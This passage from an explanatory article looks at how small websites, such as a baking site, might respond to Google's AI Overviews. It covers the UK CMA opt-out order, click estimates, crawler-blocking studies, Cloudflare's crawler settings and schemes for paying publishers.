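Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let owners withdraw single pages. The Search Console switch covers a whole site. Withdrawing single pages could help the baking site, which might withdraw its article on flat loaves, where a short answer is often enough, and leave its recipes in.

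Google argued that controls for single pages would force it to crawl pages constantly, which would burden both Google and publishers. The CMA found no evidence for this and noted that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. It did not accept publishers' requests for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode because it thought they would add complexity without a proven need. The order doesn't require Google to remove material that its models have already been trained on.

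The order protects publishers worldwide, but only where Google uses their pages in answers shown to people in the UK. It bars Google from ranking a site lower for opting out, and from retaliating against it in other countries. Google also can't get around a refusal by paying someone else to crawl the site, though it may still use open-source datasets that contain the same pages.

The figures on user response may be the most useful part for a small site, because Search Console's report on AI features has until now shown how often a site's pages appeared in them, but not how many people clicked. According to *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026), Google had to start reporting clicks from AI Overviews for UK users on 3 December. An owner with enough British readers could use their click rate to estimate how many clicks the site would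 lose in other countries by opting out.

The order doesn't make Google pay for what it uses. The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (January 2026) set out a plan to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers. In June, after Google announced more AI features for Search, the CMA said it would do that work sooner if needed.

### Why one site's opt-out restores few clicks

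When a single site opts out of Google's AI summaries, Google can usually write the summary from other sources. The searcher still sees an answer at the top of the page and has no more reason than before to click on the site's link. The site also loses any visits it got from being cited in the summary.

In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, the first ordinary result got about 23 clicks per 100 searches without a summary and 12 with one above it. The citations shared about three clicks, or roughly 0.4 for each of eight sources. For a top-ranked site that Google also cites:

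clicks if it stays in = 12 + 0.4 = 12.4

clicks if it opts out = 12 + 11*q*

Here *q* is the share of searches on which the summary disappears because the site has withdrawn. If *q* is zero, the site loses 0.4 clicks by opting out. It gains clicks if *q* is above about 4%, which could happen on a question that few other pages answer.

Some sites have more to lose by opting out. The site that estimated it got 21% of its clicks from Google's AI features would break even only if opting out removed about 40% of the summaries. This assumes that every search leading to the site shows a summary and that each summary has the average effect on ordinary clicks.

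Many sites could withdraw together. Suppose each summary has eight possible sources, Google can write it from any one of them, and each of the other seven sites opts out with probability *w*. Then the probability that all seven opt out, leaving Google with no other source, is *q* = *w*⁷.

| Share of other sites that opt out | Summaries that disappear | Clicks per 100 searches for the top site if it also opts out |
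|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 1% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 21% | 14.3 |
| 90% | 48% | 17.3 |
| All | 100% | 23.0 |

On these assumptions, more than 60% of the other sites must leave before the top site gains anything by joining them, and nearly all must leave before it recovers most of its clicks. The real threshold could be higher, since Google may have more than eight pages to choose from, or its model may be able to answer without them. It could be lower if summaries become noticeably worse well before the last source leaves. Agarwal and Sen mention this possibility, which would give publishers some bargaining power.

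A boycott would also be hard to sustain, because sites have different interests. A top-ranked site would gain if every source withdrew. A site on the second page of results gets almost no ordinary clicks, so it does better by not joining and collecting the citation clicks that others give up. Google already cites many such sites, so it would still have plenty of sources. Competing publishers who agreed to withdraw together could also face questions under competition law.

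According to Search Engine Journal, Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, a former Google employee, argue that an opt-out neither protects publishers' businesses nor gives them a meaningful choice. Rahul Jain, whose company Noble helps brands appear in AI answers, thinks opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps them. His business benefits if sites don't opt out, but the arithmetic supports his claim for a site acting alone.

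The CMA nevertheless expects the order to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. That seems plausible for a large news group whose reporting Google can't easily replace, but much less so for a baking site whose advice on flat loaves is available on many other sites.

Agarwal and Sen suggest making the source links much more prominent, or changing the page so that the summary doesn't draw attention away from other sites. Google says it has added more links within its AI answers, along with previews of the linked sites. The summaries in the experiment reduced ordinary clicks to websites by about 23 per 100 searches, and source links would need to attract nearly nine times as many clicks as they do now to make up that loss. Moving the summary further down the page might help more, since summaries at the top caused almost all of the loss.

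### The European case and the American lawsuits

The Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission in mid-2025 that publishers couldn't refuse to appear in Google's AI Overviews without losing their place in search. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. The CMA cited the investigation in June 2026 as one of the foreign cases it was following.

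Google's new switch lets a site leave the AI summaries and stay in search, which resolves part of the complaint. It doesn't settle whether Google should pay sites that stay in the summaries, or whether opting out is a real choice when it brings back so few clicks.

In the United States, the homework-help company Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued in September. Both rely mainly on competition law, arguing that Google uses its control of search to make publishers supply material for answers that compete with them.

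Agarwal and Sen's results could help such a case by showing that summaries replace visits. But Agarwal and Sen point out that their experiment can't establish a violation, because it doesn't define the market or show that Google unlawfully excluded competitors. The experiment may also be relevant to copyright cases, where courts consider whether a new use replaces the original, but it doesn't show whether a summary is similar enough to an article to infringe its copyright.

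A small site is unlikely to bring a case like this itself, but it could benefit from one if a court or regulator changed how Google treats all publishers.

### What happened to news publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Blocking crawlers from companies other than Google has always been simpler, because the site keeps its place in Google's search results. Zhao and Berman's study of news publishers is the main evidence on how blocking affects traffic. Its April 2026 revision has a new title, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*.

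Zhao and Berman used archived robots.txt files to find the week in which each publisher first blocked an AI crawler. About 75% of the 30 newspapers in their main sample blocked one of OpenAI's crawlers at some point, most of them starting in the second half of 2023. As in Padilla and colleagues' study of chatbot users, they compared publishers that had blocked a crawler with those that hadn't yet or never did.

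The fall of about 7% within six weeks appeared in three sets of traffic data, though only one estimate was clearly different from zero. Visits had followed similar paths before the block, and the fall was larger than almost any change the researchers found when they assigned blocking dates at random. Most of the newspapers made no other change to their robots.txt files at the time, so a wider site redesign is a less likely cause.

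The results differ by size. The percentages below are converted from the study's estimates.

| News sites | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main newspaper sample | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Ranked 1 to 50 | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Ranked 51 to 100 | −3% | −13% to +8% |
| Ranked 101 to 500 | +2% | −9% to +14% |

Smaller publishers may therefore lose less traffic by blocking, perhaps because chatbots rarely mentioned them anyway. But the intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be the same for publishers of all sizes, and traffic estimates are less accurate for smaller sites. Even the small publishers in this study are among the 500 largest news sites, and the median newspaper in the main sample had 3.6 million visits a day, compared with the baking site's 80,000 a month.

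The main analysis stops before May 2024 because most publishers had blocked AI crawlers by then, and because AI Overviews and Google's August 2024 update would have made later traffic changes hard to interpret. The result therefore covers an early period when few chatbots searched the web. It doesn't measure the effect of opting out of AI Overviews, or of blocking a chatbot that now sends visitors.

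The timing also casts doubt on the researchers' preferred explanation, that readers forgot about publishers whose names stopped appearing in chatbots' answers. In 2023 most chatbots answered from training data collected long before, so a block that began in August could hardly have removed a newspaper's name from their answers by September, except in the few services that searched the web. The estimated effect also became too uncertain to distinguish from zero after about 20 weeks, but it should have grown if readers were gradually forgetting the publishers.

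The study gives owners of niche sites a reason to be cautious about blocking, but not a reliable estimate of how much they would lose by it. An owner could block crawlers that only collect pages for training, since that use never produces a visit, and still admit those that fetch pages to answer questions, which sometimes leads to one.

### Cloudflare's plan to block Googlebot

Cloudflare offers its customers a stronger tool than robots.txt because it can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In July 2026, the company announced a plan that could have removed many sites from Google by accident.

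In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker divided AI crawlers by purpose into search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. Agents fetch a page on a user's behalf. From 15 September, Cloudflare would treat a crawler that combined search with training as a training crawler. Customers who had chosen to block training would then also block Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, unless they changed their settings first. Cloudflare intended the plan to pressure these companies to use separate crawlers for search and training.

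That part of the plan did not take effect. On 15 September Cloudflare instead introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). It blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot can still fetch pages for search, but a line in robots.txt tells them not to train on what they collect. Cloudflare applied this rule to the 17% of its sites that were already blocking AI training.

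The site's owner has to trust these three companies to respect the instruction, since they still receive the page. Google and Apple already honour such requests, and Microsoft is due to support the robots.txt rule in early 2027. The setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, because Cloudflare counts collecting pages to answer questions as search. An owner who wants to keep a site out of Google's summaries still has to use the switch in Search Console.

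Two stricter settings now block Googlebot, as owners feared in July. "Block" applies to the whole site, and "Block on pages with ads" applies wherever Cloudflare detects an advertisement. The baking site has advertisements on every article, so either setting would end nearly all its visits from Google.

Under the July plan, Cloudflare would also block training crawlers and agents by default on new customers' pages with advertisements. It is less clear whether that default began on schedule. Owners of new sites should check the setting, because the same option now covers Googlebot.

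### How payment schemes work

A direct licence is a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's articles for an agreed fee. This suits organisations with large archives and lawyers. Agarwal and Sen warn that small publishers lack the bargaining power to get such deals, so licensing could concentrate money and visibility among companies that already have both. An agent can negotiate for many sites at once, as Raptive hopes to do for its clients, but it still needs an AI company willing to pay.

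Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, launched in 2025, lets a website owner charge for crawling without negotiating separately with each AI company. The owner sets a price per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price and provides the page only if the crawler accepts it. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner.

A small site has too few pages to earn much this way. Suppose the baking site has 500 articles and a crawler pays a tenth of a cent to fetch each one once a week. The site would earn about $2 a month, or about $22 at one cent per page. In the earlier example, the site lost $900 a month when its page views fell by 36%. It would need about 40 crawlers paying the higher price to make up that loss.

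Cloudflare now also considers crawl counts a poor measure of a page's value. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy describes a move to payment per use. The search company Ceramic.ai pays participating sites when their pages appear in its results. You.com's version lets AI agents buy individual pieces of content as they need them. Conroy calls the work an experiment and gives no prices or earnings.

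The experiment on AI Overviews suggests how large such a payment would need to be. The top-ranked site loses about 110 visits per thousand searches when a summary appears above it. At $25 of advertising income per thousand visits, a payment of $2.75 per thousand answers would replace the site's lost advertising income, but not the members and regular readers it would have gained from those visits.

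Paying for citations might also send money to the wrong sites, because Google often cites pages other than the top results. A site that loses clicks to a summary would get nothing if the summary cited only other people's pages.

A shared licensing standard lets many sites publish their terms in the same machine-readable form. The best known is Really Simple Licensing, which began in September 2025. A site owner adds a link in robots.txt to the terms, which might allow free use with credit or require payment for each crawl or each answer. An associated collective negotiates for its members, much as a music society collects royalties for songwriters. A published price doesn't oblige anyone to pay it, so the standard depends on AI companies agreeing to the terms or on courts enforcing them.

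In a revenue pool, an AI company sets aside part of its income and divides it among publishers:

payment to a site = pool × site's share of the use

In August 2025, Perplexity announced a $42.5 million pool to be shared among websites according to visits, citations and use by its AI agents. A site that accounted for one in every 100,000 of those uses would get $425 in total. A baking site's share could easily be smaller, and the site would first have to be admitted to the scheme.

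No one seems to have published how much any of these schemes has paid a small independent site. The closest case is Google's recipe trial, whose payments Raptive considered far too low.
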